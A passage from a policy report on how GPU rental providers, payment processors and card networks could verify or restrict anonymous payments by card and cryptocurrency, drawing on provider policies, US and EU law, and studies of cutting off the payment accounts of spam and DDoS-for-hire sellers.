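Microsoft comes closest to treating the card as an identity check. According to *Build in the cloud with an Azure account*, the company asks new customers of its Azure cloud for a credit card or a non-prepaid debit card, and uses the card and a phone number to confirm that account holders are "real people and not bots". Its support guidance, *Troubleshoot a declined card*, also rules out virtual cards. For free accounts, Oracle's *OCI Cloud Free Tier FAQ* similarly rules out virtual, single-use and prepaid cards, and says that Oracle needs card details to ensure that customers are who they say they are.

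Identity here seems to mean little more than being a separate customer. Microsoft gives new customers $200 in free credit and Oracle gives $300, and both limit each customer to one free account. A card that is hard to get in quantity helps enforce that limit, even if the cloud provider never learns the holder's verified name.

Genesis Cloud, a neocloud, accepts only cards that support 3-D Secure, the issuer's check on the person paying, "to prevent fraud", according to Panchal's *Payment Method Requirements for Genesis Cloud Services*, a help page from April 2025. The company also refuses prepaid cards and cards already tied to another Genesis account, though customers can ask for an exception. Lambda, a larger neocloud, has a stricter rule and gives no reason for it. Lambda's *Managing billing* says that the company takes only major credit cards, which excludes debit cards too, and that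 it flags purchases made over a VPN as suspicious.

Google listed prepaid and virtual cards as unsupported payment methods in Google Cloud's 2024 billing help, without explaining why. It also refuses both in every country for Workspace, its office software, according to Google's *Payment options in my country*. DigitalOcean, a mid-sized cloud provider, refuses prepaid and virtual cards but accepts stablecoins from some customers, which suggests that it doesn't refuse the cards mainly to keep out anonymous payers.

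Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud, accepts prepaid cards from certain issuers and advises against them only because an empty card can lead to a failed payment and a suspended account. Runpod, a neocloud, also accepts prepaid cards and asks for at least $100 per deposit. It sells credit in advance, so an empty card costs it little. Lambda bills weekly for past use, so an empty card could leave it with an unpaid bill. Billing risk probably explains much of the variation in providers' card policies, although none of them says so.

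All these rules apply to customers who sign up online with a card. Businesses can often pay by invoice and bank transfer. Google Cloud suggests in *Add, remove, or update a payment method* that customers who need other options try a local reseller, which may accept more forms of payment. A customer who does so is hidden behind the reseller's account, as in the earlier example of Lindner Imaging.

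### Blocking by card type or issuer

A provider that wants to refuse prepaid cards looks up each card's issuer number in a table and declines any card listed as prepaid. Payment processors can automate this, so the control is cheap even for a small host, but it is imprecise. In *Cards bin lookup says debit but Azure subscription says prepaid!*, a customer of the digital bank Revolut complained that Azure had rejected several cards as prepaid, although a public lookup listed them as debit cards. M (2026) reported in *Revolut Debit Cards not Accepted?* that Azure had refused a Revolut debit card that worked at Google Cloud and AWS. These are individual complaints and cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

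Failing to identify a restricted card matters more for control than wrongly blocking an ordinary one. Some crypto-funded cards are debit cards that draw on a wallet, and Hyman also describes credit cards secured by a cryptocurrency deposit. A table may list either as an ordinary debit or credit card, so even Lambda's credit-only rule would not exclude all of them. Virtual cards are even harder to identify because an issuer can use the same number range for virtual and physical cards.

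Refusing cards from particular issuers would be more selective, provided that weak checks are concentrated among a few of them. Hamad found some concentration in 54 issuer-number records, which the team matched to more than 35 brands. Of these records, 32 belonged to cards available without identity checks. Those 32 contained only 22 distinct numbers, and seven brands shared one of them. Hamad concludes that action against a few issuers could have an outsized effect on anonymous cards.

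But the provider sees only the issuer's number, not the brand, so it cannot tell a careless brand from a careful one that shares the number. Blocking Rain would turn away customers of most of the consumer brands that Tiger Research examined, including people who had passed a proper check. A block list would also need constant updating, because the number of brands more than doubled in the five months to September and a brand that loses one issuer can look for another. Pressing the issuer to fix or drop the careless brand would avoid much of the harm to legitimate customers, but a single GPU host has little leverage over an issuer.

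### Caps and second instruments

A provider can cap how much it accepts from a card instead of refusing the card. The cap is weak if customers can split a bill across several cards, which AWS has allowed since October 2024 (AWS, 2024). With a cap of $1,000 per card, the start-up could still pay its $3,360 bill with four cards.

A cap per account closes that gap because it applies to everything the customer spends. Runpod already has one, which it introduced to protect against runaway bills. The default limit is $80 an hour, enough for 32 H100s at $2.50 each, and Runpod raises it automatically as the account builds up a history of spending. A cap meant to control anonymous access would have to stay in place until the customer passed an identity check.

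Customers could still split an order across accounts. Genesis Cloud makes this harder by refusing cards already in use on another account, but this is less effective when a customer can get a new virtual card number for each account. The payment processor may detect other patterns, and Runpod warns customers that using several different cards within a short period can trigger a block.

Issuers and brands can also set caps. The Economist reports that a few crypto-card brands cap how much users can pay vendors such as Starlink, the satellite-internet company whose products Russian forces use illicitly. A brand could do the same for GPU hosts if it could identify them, though none appears to have done so.

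The remaining option is to accept a prepaid or crypto-funded card only after the customer has also registered an identity-linked bank account or card. Google Cloud has a related rule for billing reasons. Self-serve customers must keep a valid payment method on file even for services paid for with prepaid credit, or the services stop. The second account would give investigators a verified name to follow up. This would work best alongside the same-name comparison described earlier, since otherwise the account could belong to anybody. The provider would also need to check periodically that the account is still usable, much as Microsoft requests a new card authorisation when spending reaches a set threshold.

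Customers who have only a prepaid card can't sign up if the provider requires a second payment method. Metsanou Nanfack (2024), in *Prepaid Visa card not accepted by Azure*, wrote from Cameroon that he had created a prepaid card to sign up for Azure and that credit cards were difficult to get there. The reply on the forum repeated Microsoft's rule. A provider could instead let such customers prove their identity directly and then accept their prepaid cards, much as Genesis Cloud makes exceptions on request. That would take staff time and require the KYC check that the payment rule was meant to avoid.

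## Limiting direct payment in cryptocurrency

When a customer pays directly from a cryptocurrency wallet, the compute provider receives a wallet address instead of a card issuer's approval. How much the address reveals depends on who holds the wallet and how well an investigator can follow its earlier payments. Limits on these payments for GPU rental would probably draw on the existing practices of cryptocurrency exchanges and payment companies.

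### From the wallet to the provider

Suppose the start-up with eight H100s pays its $3,360 bill in a dollar stablecoin from a self-hosted wallet. The provider displays an amount and an address, usually a new address for each order so that it can match payments to customers. The wallet software creates an instruction to transfer 3,360 tokens and signs it with the private key, the secret number that controls the wallet. The computers that maintain the public ledger check the signature and run the stablecoin's smart contract, which lowers the start-up's balance and raises the provider's. The provider watches the ledger and credits the start-up's account once the transfer appears final.

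The provider can then look up the sending address's earlier payments on the ledger. If the start-up had paid from a hosted wallet, the exchange would normally have sent the tokens from a pool it keeps for all its customers, so only the exchange would know which customer had paid.

Many providers leave cryptocurrency payments to a payment processor, which displays the wallet address, receives the tokens, converts them to dollars and sends the provider a bank transfer that may cover many customers' orders.

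| Party | Direct, from a self-hosted wallet | Direct, from a hosted wallet | Through a processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | The sending address and its public history | An address belonging to the exchange | An order marked as paid, and whatever else the processor passes on |
| Customer's exchange | Not involved | The customer's verified name, the amount and the destination | The same, if the wallet is hosted |
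| Processor | Not involved | Not involved | The sending address and order number, often with an email and IP address |
| Stablecoin issuer | The public ledger | The public ledger | The public ledger, and the processor's identity if it redeems tokens directly |

A provider that uses a payment processor may know less about the payer than one that accepts cryptocurrency directly. If the cloud rule proposed in 2024 took effect, a provider using a payment processor would have to get wallet addresses from that processor to keep the required records.

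A stablecoin issuer knows little about the people who spend its tokens. FinCEN's proposed rule *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (June 2026) describes many issuers as dealing directly with a few large companies, often exchanges, which then distribute the tokens to everyone else.

### How investigators trace an address

Blockchain tracing starts by grouping addresses that probably have the same owner. A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and the payer must sign for each, so an investigator assumes one person controls them all. Payments also often return change to a new address, which the investigator tries to identify and add to the group.

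The investigator then looks for a group of addresses that belongs to a known business. For *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services to learn which addresses these services used. A label for one address applied to its whole group, so the transactions identified a very large number of addresses. Finally, if money passed between the suspect's address and an exchange, the investigator can get the customer's name through a subpoena or a request to a foreign government. A compute provider has no such power, so it can usually trace a payment to an exchange but not to a person.

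Neither of these Bitcoin methods applies to most stablecoins, which circulate on ledgers such as Ethereum and Tron, where each ordinary transfer comes from one account and leaves no change. Investigators rely more on deposit addresses, which an exchange gives each customer for paying money in. Two wallets that send money to the same deposit address probably belong to the same customer. In *Address Clustering Heuristics for Ethereum* (2020), Friedhelm Victor found that this and two other methods could group 17.9 per cent of the active user addresses in Ethereum's first four years. That figure does not measure how often the groups were right.

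Evidence on accuracy is thin and mostly concerns Bitcoin. Meiklejohn and colleagues estimated that their first rule for identifying change was wrong about 13 per cent of the time, and refined it until the estimate fell below 1 per cent. They had to judge errors from later activity on the ledger because they did not know the true owners. Nine years later, *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2022), by Malte Möser and Arvind Narayanan, still described the usual methods as not rigorously evaluated. Möser and Narayanan built a test set of payments whose change was known and showed that change could be predicted more accurately. They also had to guard against "cluster collapse", in which a few wrong links merge the addresses of unrelated businesses into one enormous group.

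Independent tests of commercial tracing tools are even scarcer. When the US prosecuted the operator of Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' coins, an expert from the tracing firm Chainalysis said she knew of no scientific evidence that the firm's software was accurate. The judge still admitted the tracing evidence in 2024, and a jury convicted the operator. There appears to be no published error rate for tracing stablecoin payments to GPU hosts. An investigator can compare a trace with the exchange's records before acting on it, but a provider that automatically rejects customers because of a trace has no comparable way to discover its mistakes.

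### Mixing, privacy coins and frozen tokens

A mixing service, or mixer, takes in coins from many people and pays out equivalent amounts, so that an observer cannot tell whose money went where. Tracing can often show that a payment came through a mixer, and a provider could refuse it for that reason. Privacy coins are cryptocurrencies that hide the sender, recipient or amount on the ledger itself. The provider knows the money has arrived, but neither it nor an investigator can reliably trace the payment back. Refusing privacy coins is probably the least disruptive limit a provider could adopt, since a customer willing to be traced can pay in a stablecoin.

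Deciding which payments count as mixed is harder. In 2023, FinCEN proposed that financial institutions report transactions involving mixing outside the United States. The definition included pooling funds, splitting transactions, swapping one digital asset for another and using single-use wallets, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Crypto Brief*. A company that opened a separate wallet to pay one GPU bill could therefore have counted as mixing. FinCEN withdrew the proposal in October 2026, citing concerns that it could discourage legitimate activity and burden financial institutions with reports.

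Stablecoins also give the authorities a power they don't have over bitcoin, because the issuer of a major stablecoin can usually instruct its smart contract to block an address so that the holder can't move the tokens. The issuer can do this without knowing who the holder is. In the June proposal, FinCEN cites a 2025 US forfeiture action against more than $225.3 million in stablecoins allegedly linked to investment fraud. An April 2026 proposal from FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, would require issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*.

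Freezing a customer's tokens would add little to what an ordinary GPU host can already do. A host that learns partway through a rental that the customer is using a false name can shut off the machines itself. A freeze would matter more when a customer rents from many small hosts that do not share information, because it would stop payments to all of them at once. It could not recover computing time already used, and it would come too late if the customer had already moved the tokens.

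### Four rules, from refusal to screening

The strictest option is to refuse all cryptocurrency. The provider then learns whatever a card or bank transfer reveals about the customer. The rule is cheap to run, and the provider mainly loses business. Customers can easily avoid it by spending the same stablecoins through a crypto-funded card or paying a reseller that accepts them. The rule could also leave investigators with less evidence if a customer switches from stablecoins, which leave a permanent public record, to a prepaid card bought with cash, which may leave no useful record. A ban on cryptocurrency therefore makes little sense unless the provider also restricts unverified cards.

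A provider could instead accept cryptocurrency only from hosted wallets at regulated exchanges. It could enforce this by checking each sending address against a tracing firm's list of exchange addresses, or by using a checkout page where customers log in to their exchange and approve the payment. If an investigator asks, the provider can then name the exchange, which should hold the customer's verified identity. This suits a small host, which would pay for the address lists or checkout service but would not have to examine passports.

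Deciding which exchanges qualify is difficult because a licence in one country may involve much weaker checks than a licence in another. Lists of exchange addresses are also incomplete, so some permitted payments would fail. One self-hosted wallet funding ten accounts suggests a single customer, but ten payments from an exchange's pooled address could come from one customer or ten. Unless the exchange passes on a customer identifier, the provider therefore loses some of the evidence that would help it detect split orders.

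Under a third rule, the provider accepts payment from a self-hosted wallet only after verifying the customer's identity and control of the wallet. Suppose Alder Robotics, the invented company that ordered 64 H100s, wants to pay in stablecoins. The provider runs its ordinary KYC check, then sends Alder a random phrase to sign with the wallet's private key. The provider can check the signature against the wallet's public address, and only someone with the key could have produced it. The provider then registers the address and holds payments from any other. Nearly all the expense is in the KYC check, since the signature check costs almost nothing. However, a company wallet that needs several people's approval may not support the signature check.

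This is the closest equivalent to the same-name rule for bank transfers, but it proves less. A signature shows that somebody with the key cooperated at one moment, not that Alder owns the money, and several people can hold copies of one key. In the earlier case of Lindner Imaging, the provider asked questions because the Singapore subsidiary's name was on the bank transfer. If the subsidiary had sent tokens to Lindner's registered wallet and Lindner had paid from there, the provider would have seen only the expected address unless it examined the wallet's history.

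The loosest rule would let providers accept any cryptocurrency but require them to screen the sending address. A tracing firm checks the address against its records for links to sanctioned parties, thefts, mixers and other risks. Each check is cheap, but somebody has to review the alerts, and some will involve people who innocently received money with such links. US providers already have a reason to screen, because sanctions law forbids them to deal with blocked persons whatever the payment method, and the Treasury publishes some of their wallet addresses.

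Wallet screening does not identify the customer, and a new wallet funded with clean money will usually pass. Screening is also poorly suited to the 2026 remote-access rule. Most companies the rule covers are not under blocking sanctions, and no public list of their wallets appears to exist, so a Chinese company could receive a perfect score even if it paid openly from its own wallet.

For export controls, the third rule gives the provider the most useful information, but most of that information comes from the KYC check and would be just as useful if the customer paid by card. The second rule makes more sense where a KYC check is impractical, because it at least gives investigators a named institution to approach.

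### What existing law requires

The "travel rule" requires financial institutions to send identifying information along with a payment. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, extended it to cryptocurrency exchanges in 2019. When a customer of one exchange sends tokens to a customer of another, the first exchange must pass on information about both. The standard lets countries set a threshold of up to 1,000 dollars or euros, but the EU has had no minimum since the end of 2024. When a customer transfers more than €1,000 to or from a self-hosted wallet, EU exchanges must also assess whether the customer controls that wallet. This requirement resembles the third rule.

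The US threshold is $3,000. In October 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering it to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad, while keeping $3,000 for domestic ones (Federal Reserve, 2020). They dropped the plan in November 2026. The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026) reports that FinCEN gave three reasons: more than five years had passed, the industry had changed, and further public input would help. At the assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, $250 buys 100 GPU-hours and $3,000 buys 1,200, enough to run eight H100s for a little over six days.

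The start-up's $3,360 payment would exceed even the higher threshold, but that alone would not give the compute provider the start-up's name. If both used exchanges, the information would go to the provider's exchange, and the provider would still have to persuade the exchange to share it. If either used a self-hosted wallet, there would be no second institution to send or receive the information.

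FinCEN tried to address this gap in December 2020 with a proposal in the Federal Register (2020). It allowed only 15 days for public comment, arguing that national security required speed. Banks and money services businesses, which include exchanges, would have had to keep records of transactions above $3,000 with self-hosted wallets. If transactions within 24 hours totaled more than $10,000, they would also have had to file reports and verify identity. National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* explains that these duties would have extended to the person on the other side of the transaction, who might have no relationship with the institution.

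The proposal's effect on GPU rental would have depended on where the provider kept its cryptocurrency. If the start-up had paid from its self-hosted wallet into the provider's account at a US exchange, the exchange would have had to keep a record of the $3,360 payment. For Alder's $115,200, it would also have had to file a report. If the provider had taken the tokens into a self-hosted wallet, neither duty would have applied, because a GPU host is not a bank or money services business.

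On 5 October 2026, FinCEN (2026) withdrew both this proposal and the one on mixing as part of what it called the Trump administration's "deregulatory agenda". (Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* had already reported a withdrawal in August 2024.) The US government has therefore abandoned its most direct attempt to identify people who pay from self-hosted wallets, so a version specifically for GPU customers seems less likely in the near term.

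The GENIUS Act, a US law signed in July 2025, regulates the companies that issue stablecoins. It treats permitted issuers as financial institutions and requires them to identify customers, prevent money laundering and comply with sanctions. According to The Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), only authorised companies may issue payment stablecoins from 18 January 2027, and exchanges and similar businesses may not deal in stablecoins that fail to comply from 18 July 2028.

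The June 2026 proposal on customer identification would require a stablecoin issuer to identify people who open an account or otherwise deal with it directly, such as by buying tokens from it. It would not have to identify people just because they hold its tokens. One of the proposal's examples of activity outside this duty is a person sending stablecoins from a self-hosted wallet to a vendor to buy goods, which is very close to the start-up paying its GPU bill. FinCEN and the banking agencies considered having every transfer create a customer relationship, but judged this "nearly impossible" to implement and potentially crippling to the industry, since issuers would have to identify users all over the world.

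If a GPU host redeemed its stablecoins directly with the issuer, the issuer would have to identify the host, but the customer who paid with them would remain unidentified. Under the April proposal, an issuer's customer-facing duties would likewise generally extend only to direct relationships, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. An issuer can also freeze tokens held by people with whom it has no direct relationship, because the smart contract can block any address.

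Neither proposal was final by mid-November 2026. *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK* (Keely, 2026) reported on 19 November that the Treasury had submitted anti-money-laundering standards for final review. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) still listed customer identification as a proposal that month. Mayer Brown noted when the April proposal came out that it would give issuers 12 months to prepare. If the final rule keeps that period, its duties would begin in late 2027 at the earliest.

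EU law will go further against anonymity from 10 July 2027. The regulation that tightens the limits on prepaid cards will also ban crypto-asset service providers, such as exchanges, from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that let users hide transactions, including with privacy coins. The ban applies to financial businesses and doesn't stop people from holding self-hosted wallets. It also doesn't appear to stop a GPU host from accepting a privacy coin into one. The host would have trouble converting the coin into euros through an EU exchange, though, which may be enough to deter it from accepting the coin.

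All these laws bind financial businesses. A government would need a separate legal basis, such as an expanded version of the 2024 proposal, to impose any of the four rules on companies that rent out GPUs.

### Purchases by software agents

The four rules assume that a customer opens an account and then pays. A newer way of paying dispenses with the account. x402 is an open standard, named after the web's long-unused "Payment Required" code, that lets a web server charge for a single request. Coinbase's *How it works*, documentation from the exchange that developed the standard, describes an exchange of messages that would run as follows if a program bought $20 of GPU credit, an hour's use of eight H100s at the assumed price:

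1. The program asks the provider's server for the credit.
2. The server replies that payment is required, and gives the price, the recipient and the payment options it accepts.
3. The program signs a payment of $20 with its wallet's key and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server sends the payment to a facilitator, a company that checks whether it is valid and reports back.
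5. If it is valid, the server prepares the credit.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment, and the facilitator confirms that it has done so.
7. The server delivers the credit with a confirmation of payment.

The program needs no password or card. Cloudflare's documentation says that clients need only a cryptocurrency wallet, and that the facilitator verifies payments and submits them to the ledger but does not hold the money. Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* adds that the payer can be a browser, a script or an AI agent, and that each signature authorises one transfer of a set amount.

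An agent wallet lets a software agent sign purchases without asking anyone. A person or company funds the wallet and may set a spending limit. Coinbase offers such wallets for paying x402 services. An agent running a long experiment could use one to buy more computing time when its credit ran low. There appear to be no public figures on how much GPU time agents buy this way, and the documentation describes paying for online services in general.

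Small automatic purchases make thresholds on individual payments much less useful. Paying by the hour, the start-up would make 168 payments of $20 in a week, each far below $3,000. The public ledger may not list these payments separately. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, runs an x402 service that combines many signed payments into a single settlement to make purchases worth less than a cent economical. An investigator would probably have to ask Circle for records of the individual purchases. To enforce a threshold, a compute provider would have to add up each wallet's payments over time, and a customer could still avoid it by using several wallets.

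The third of the four rules would still work. Every x402 payment already carries the wallet's signature, so a provider could verify the owner once, register the wallet and let the agent buy repeatedly without further checks. This would require the account setup that x402 was meant to make unnecessary, but only at the start. The provider would also learn who is responsible for the agent, which it could not learn from a check at each purchase with no human present. Requiring a hosted wallet would be a looser rule, because the exchange would know the wallet's owner but the provider would know only the exchange.

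### The financial-privacy objection

Opponents of these rules argue that people should be able to make ordinary purchases without creating a record for the government. Coin Center, a US research and advocacy group for cryptocurrency, said that lowering the travel-rule threshold to $250 would expose more everyday transactions to "warrantless financial surveillance", The Block reports. The Digital Chamber, an industry association, objected that the self-hosted wallet proposal required information that users often could not find out, because wallet addresses do not include names.

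For GPU rental, the practical objection is weaker and the privacy objection is in one respect stronger. A provider can ask its own customer for a name before it starts the machines, which is much easier than identifying a stranger on the other side of a transfer. But once it links that name to a self-hosted wallet, it can read the wallet's whole payment history, including salaries, supplier payments and donations, whereas a provider that takes a card sees only its own charges. Anyone who stole the provider's records could track the customer's wallet for years.

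FinCEN replied in 2020 that the danger justified the intrusion. It cited ransomware, sanctions evasion and weapons proliferation, and said that in 2017 and 2018 it had seen at least 17 transactions above $10,000 between US financial institutions and self-hosted wallets tied to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking operation. FinCEN's count is good evidence that dangerous users of self-hosted wallets deal with regulated businesses, but it does not show how many innocent people's records an institution would have to collect to find one dangerous user. There is no comparable count for GPU customers.

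Defenders of the rules can also point out that people who pay by card or bank transfer gave up this kind of anonymity long ago. US courts have generally accepted that reasoning. In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a customer had no constitutional privacy interest in an exchange's records of his bitcoin transactions, or in the public ledger. The ruling concerns what the government may obtain without a warrant. Whether a compute provider should have to collect the information is a policy question, and the withdrawals of October and November 2026 suggest that the current US administration gives privacy considerable weight. National Law Review interprets the October decisions the same way.

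A provider could reduce the intrusion by letting customers register a wallet that they use only for computing. That would keep most of their other spending out of the provider's files, but it would also leave an address-screening service with almost no history to examine. The provider would then rely on its KYC check, which it needs to run anyway for a customer renting 64 H100s. The privacy objection is stronger against identifying someone who wants to spend $20, because the provider would gain lasting access to that person's finances just to learn about a rental far too small to matter under the 2026 rule.

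## Enlisting card networks and acquirers

Visa and Mastercard have far more leverage than a single GPU host and could use their network rules to make hosts verify customers, even in countries whose governments don't plan to require it. Neither company appears to have announced such a rule. The precedents that researchers have measured targeted sellers of counterfeit goods and of cyberattacks, so they are better evidence about cutting off a seller than about identifying a buyer.

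### From rulebook to merchant

Most merchants sign a contract with an acquirer, or with a payment processor that works for one, rather than with a card network. The contract requires them to follow the network's rules. If a merchant breaks a rule, the network can fine the acquirer, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant. The network can also stop an acquirer from signing up more merchants. The acquirer has to cover refunds if a merchant disappears, which gives it another reason to avoid businesses that look troublesome. Networks also oversee the crypto-card brands in Hamad's report indirectly.

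Card networks have stricter rules for businesses they class as high-risk. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how Visa tightened its rules in 2011, largely in response to online sales of counterfeit goods. Visa added pharmacies to a high-risk list that already included gambling. An acquirer that wanted to sign up high-risk online merchants needed $100 million in equity capital and a good record in risk management. Visa also required processors and sales agents that dealt in high-risk products to register, and raised its fines. Visa has since replaced that programme, but both networks still make acquirers register merchants in sectors such as gambling and adult content.

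Merchants labelled high-risk pay more for card processing. McCoy and colleagues reported that a low-risk shop might pay less than 2 per cent of its sales, while a high-risk merchant might pay 10 per cent or more. Acquirers also commonly held back 10 per cent of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover later losses. On Alder Robotics' order of $115,200, those terms would cost the GPU host at least $11,520 in fees and delay another $11,520 by up to six months. A GPU host would probably get better terms today than an online pharmacy got in 2012, but even a smaller surcharge would matter to a business with thin margins.

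Once a merchant accepts cards, its acquirer watches for fraud and disputed charges, and may hire a firm to scan the merchant's website or make test purchases. An acquirer that drops a merchant for certain reasons, such as money laundering or too many disputed charges, must add the merchant and its principal owners to a Mastercard list called MATCH. The entry stays for five years. Other acquirers must check the list before they sign up a merchant, and although they may accept a listed business, many refuse. For a small GPU host, a listing could do more damage than a fine.

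Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the networks enforce these rules. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues wrote that they knew of little public documentation on how often networks used their threats of fines and expulsion. They judged that the pressure at the time was not enough to stop spam-advertised sales.

### A possible rule for GPU hosts

A network rule for GPU rental could combine these existing tools as follows:

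1. The network adopts a merchant category code for GPU rental, with a definition that says which chips count.
2. Before processing payments for a GPU host, the acquirer registers it with the network and records who owns it, where its machines are and how it checks customers.
3. The host verifies the identity of any customer whose spending over 30 days passes a set amount, counting all the cards and accounts that it can link to that customer.
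4. The acquirer inspects a sample of the host's customer files each year and arranges test purchases above the set amount.
5. If the host fails, the acquirer gives it a deadline to fix the problem. After that come fines and, in the end, termination and a place on the MATCH list.

Mastercard has a rule that resembles the third step. Since October 2021, it has required acquirers to certify that websites selling adult content verify the age and identity of the people who upload it or appear in it. The rule doesn't cover the people who pay for the content, but it shows that a card network can make merchants carry out identity checks that neither the network nor the acquirer could do itself.

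A card network could introduce such a rule by amending its contracts, without new legislation. The rule would apply to hosts in Malaysia or Norway as well as Texas, so it would cover rentals of chips located in the United States, which the 2026 remote-access rule leaves out. It would not cover payments by bank transfer, which larger customers generally use, or a provider that stops accepting cards and takes only cryptocurrency.

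The set amount could apply to everything a customer spends with the host, including bank transfers. A network can attach almost any condition to accepting its cards, but its acquirers would have trouble checking payments that never pass through them and would have to rely on the host's own books.

### What a merchant category code would show

An acquirer assigns a merchant's category code based on the merchant's main line of business. GPU hosts probably currently share broad codes with web hosts and software consultancies, such as 4816 (computer network and information services) or 7372 (computer programming and data processing). A card issuer that wanted to find GPU rentals would therefore have to recognise the hosts by name.

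With a separate merchant category code for GPU rental, an issuer could tell when a cardholder paid a GPU host. It could add up what one cardholder spent at ten hosts, which none of those hosts could do alone. It could also refuse GPU rental on prepaid cards with unverified holders. US banks already use the gambling code to block payments. The few crypto-card brands that cap spending at sensitive vendors would no longer need their own list of GPU hosts.

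The code would not show how many chips the customer had rented. The $115,200 that Alder pays for its 64 H100s would also cover about two and a half days on 758 H100s, enough to pass the threshold of the 2026 rule, or several months on a few dozen cheaper chips. The issuer would see the same code and amount each time. It also would not know whether Alder was using the machines itself, reselling them or training a model for somebody in Shanghai.

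Visa and Mastercard let merchants attach itemised invoice data to purchases on business cards, so a network could ask GPU hosts to list the chip type and hours used. The itemised data would not solve the problem of identifying the customer, because a host can only report the customer it knows about.

The new code would identify neoclouds and small hosts more reliably than large clouds, which are the biggest sellers of computing power. A bill from Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud may combine GPU time with storage, databases and email, so the provider would either keep its general code or have to charge for GPUs separately.

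Merchant codes also work only if acquirers assign them honestly. Levchenko and colleagues found in 2010 that 85 per cent of their purchases from spam-advertised pharmacies carried the proper pharmacy code, and thought the fines for miscoding might explain this. Visa then put the pharmacy codes on its high-risk list. According to McCoy and colleagues, miscoding rose from roughly 10 per cent of pharmaceutical transactions in 2010 to almost half over an eight-month period, and was close to 70 per cent in the last two months of the study. Pharmacies appeared on card statements as cosmetics sellers and grocery stores. Miscoding would be easier for a GPU host, which could pass as a web host or a software company and might actually be one.

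### The banks behind spam

The idea of using acquirers against online sellers owes much to a study by Levchenko and colleagues. They collected nearly one billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, identified the sites that sold pharmaceuticals, counterfeit software and replica luxury goods, and bought from them. For 76 purchases, the card issuer told them which bank had acted as acquirer, and there were only 13 such banks. Three of these banks handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam that advertised each seller.

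Spammers could cheaply replace almost everything except a merchant account. A new domain name cost under a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. But a merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and the researchers could not find a provider that would supply even an indirect one in less than five days. They kept placing test orders for four months after the main study, and although many sellers changed banks, only one new bank appeared. They suggested that American card issuers refuse payments with certain category codes when the money was going to a blacklisted bank, and update the blacklist through test purchases.

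This was evidence that a bottleneck existed, but it did not show what would happen if somebody closed it. The 95 per cent figure also assumes that every site run by the same seller used the same bank, an assumption the researchers' purchases mostly supported.

McCoy and colleagues then observed real attempts. From late 2011, brand owners in industries such as pharmaceuticals and software bought counterfeits of their own products and reported the sales to the card networks. Each network identified the acquirer from the transaction and told it to deal with the merchant. The researchers followed 40 sales organisations, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 purchases over about two years, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained data on roughly 170 complaints.

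In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account named in a complaint disappeared from use within 30 days. The researchers compared what sellers did next with what happened after accounts fell out of use without a complaint:

| Next test purchase from the same seller | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
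| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints clearly led to sellers losing their banks, but most found another, and the share that stopped taking orders was nearly the same with or without a complaint. That overall result combines two trades that differed. After a complaint, no further purchase succeeded for 6 of 16 software accounts, compared with 4 of 32 pharmaceutical accounts. These numbers are small, and some refusals came from sellers who had learned to recognise test buyers.

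Other evidence supports this for software. A major manufacturer had targeted all the software sellers at once and complained again whenever one opened a new account. One seller told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for another bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had shut. The pharmaceutical campaign was less consistent, and its targets had more money. McCoy and colleagues concluded that complaints work when someone persistently pursues every seller, and that removing accounts sporadically mainly raises sellers' costs. Those costs could be serious, since a seller that lost its bank might also forfeit more than $1 million in withheld revenue.

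Few sellers seem to have escaped by switching to other payment methods. Some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success, and some pharmacies turned to Western Union or bank debits. But cryptocurrency was still a novelty to most shoppers in 2012, so there is little reason to expect the same result today.

### Attack services that lost PayPal

The case closest to GPU rental involved PayPal rather than a card network. Booters sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. They sell these attacks by subscription, so the customer is in effect renting time on somebody else's machines. In 2014, most booters took card payments through PayPal.

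Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, monitored the PayPal accounts of 60 booters for about six weeks and focused on 23 that could accept PayPal at least half the time. They then reported the accounts to PayPal, which investigated, froze the money in those that broke its terms and looked for other booters on its own. The average working life of an account fell from about eight days to about three. PayPal was unavailable at these booters 20 per cent of the time before the campaign and 63 per cent during it. Seven of the 23 shut down, and most of the others added Bitcoin or another alternative.

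There was no comparison group, so some of the seven might have closed anyway. But one defunct booter blamed PayPal on its front page, and others kept opening new PayPal accounts after losing the money in the old ones, which they probably wouldn't have done if Bitcoin had worked as well. Karami and colleagues also had leaked or published records from three services. At the two that accepted PayPal, 15 and 23 per cent of registered users became paying subscribers, compared with less than 2 per cent at the third, which took only Bitcoin. Heavy press coverage of the third service may have attracted people who were just curious, but 42 of its 225 support tickets came from users who wanted to pay by PayPal.

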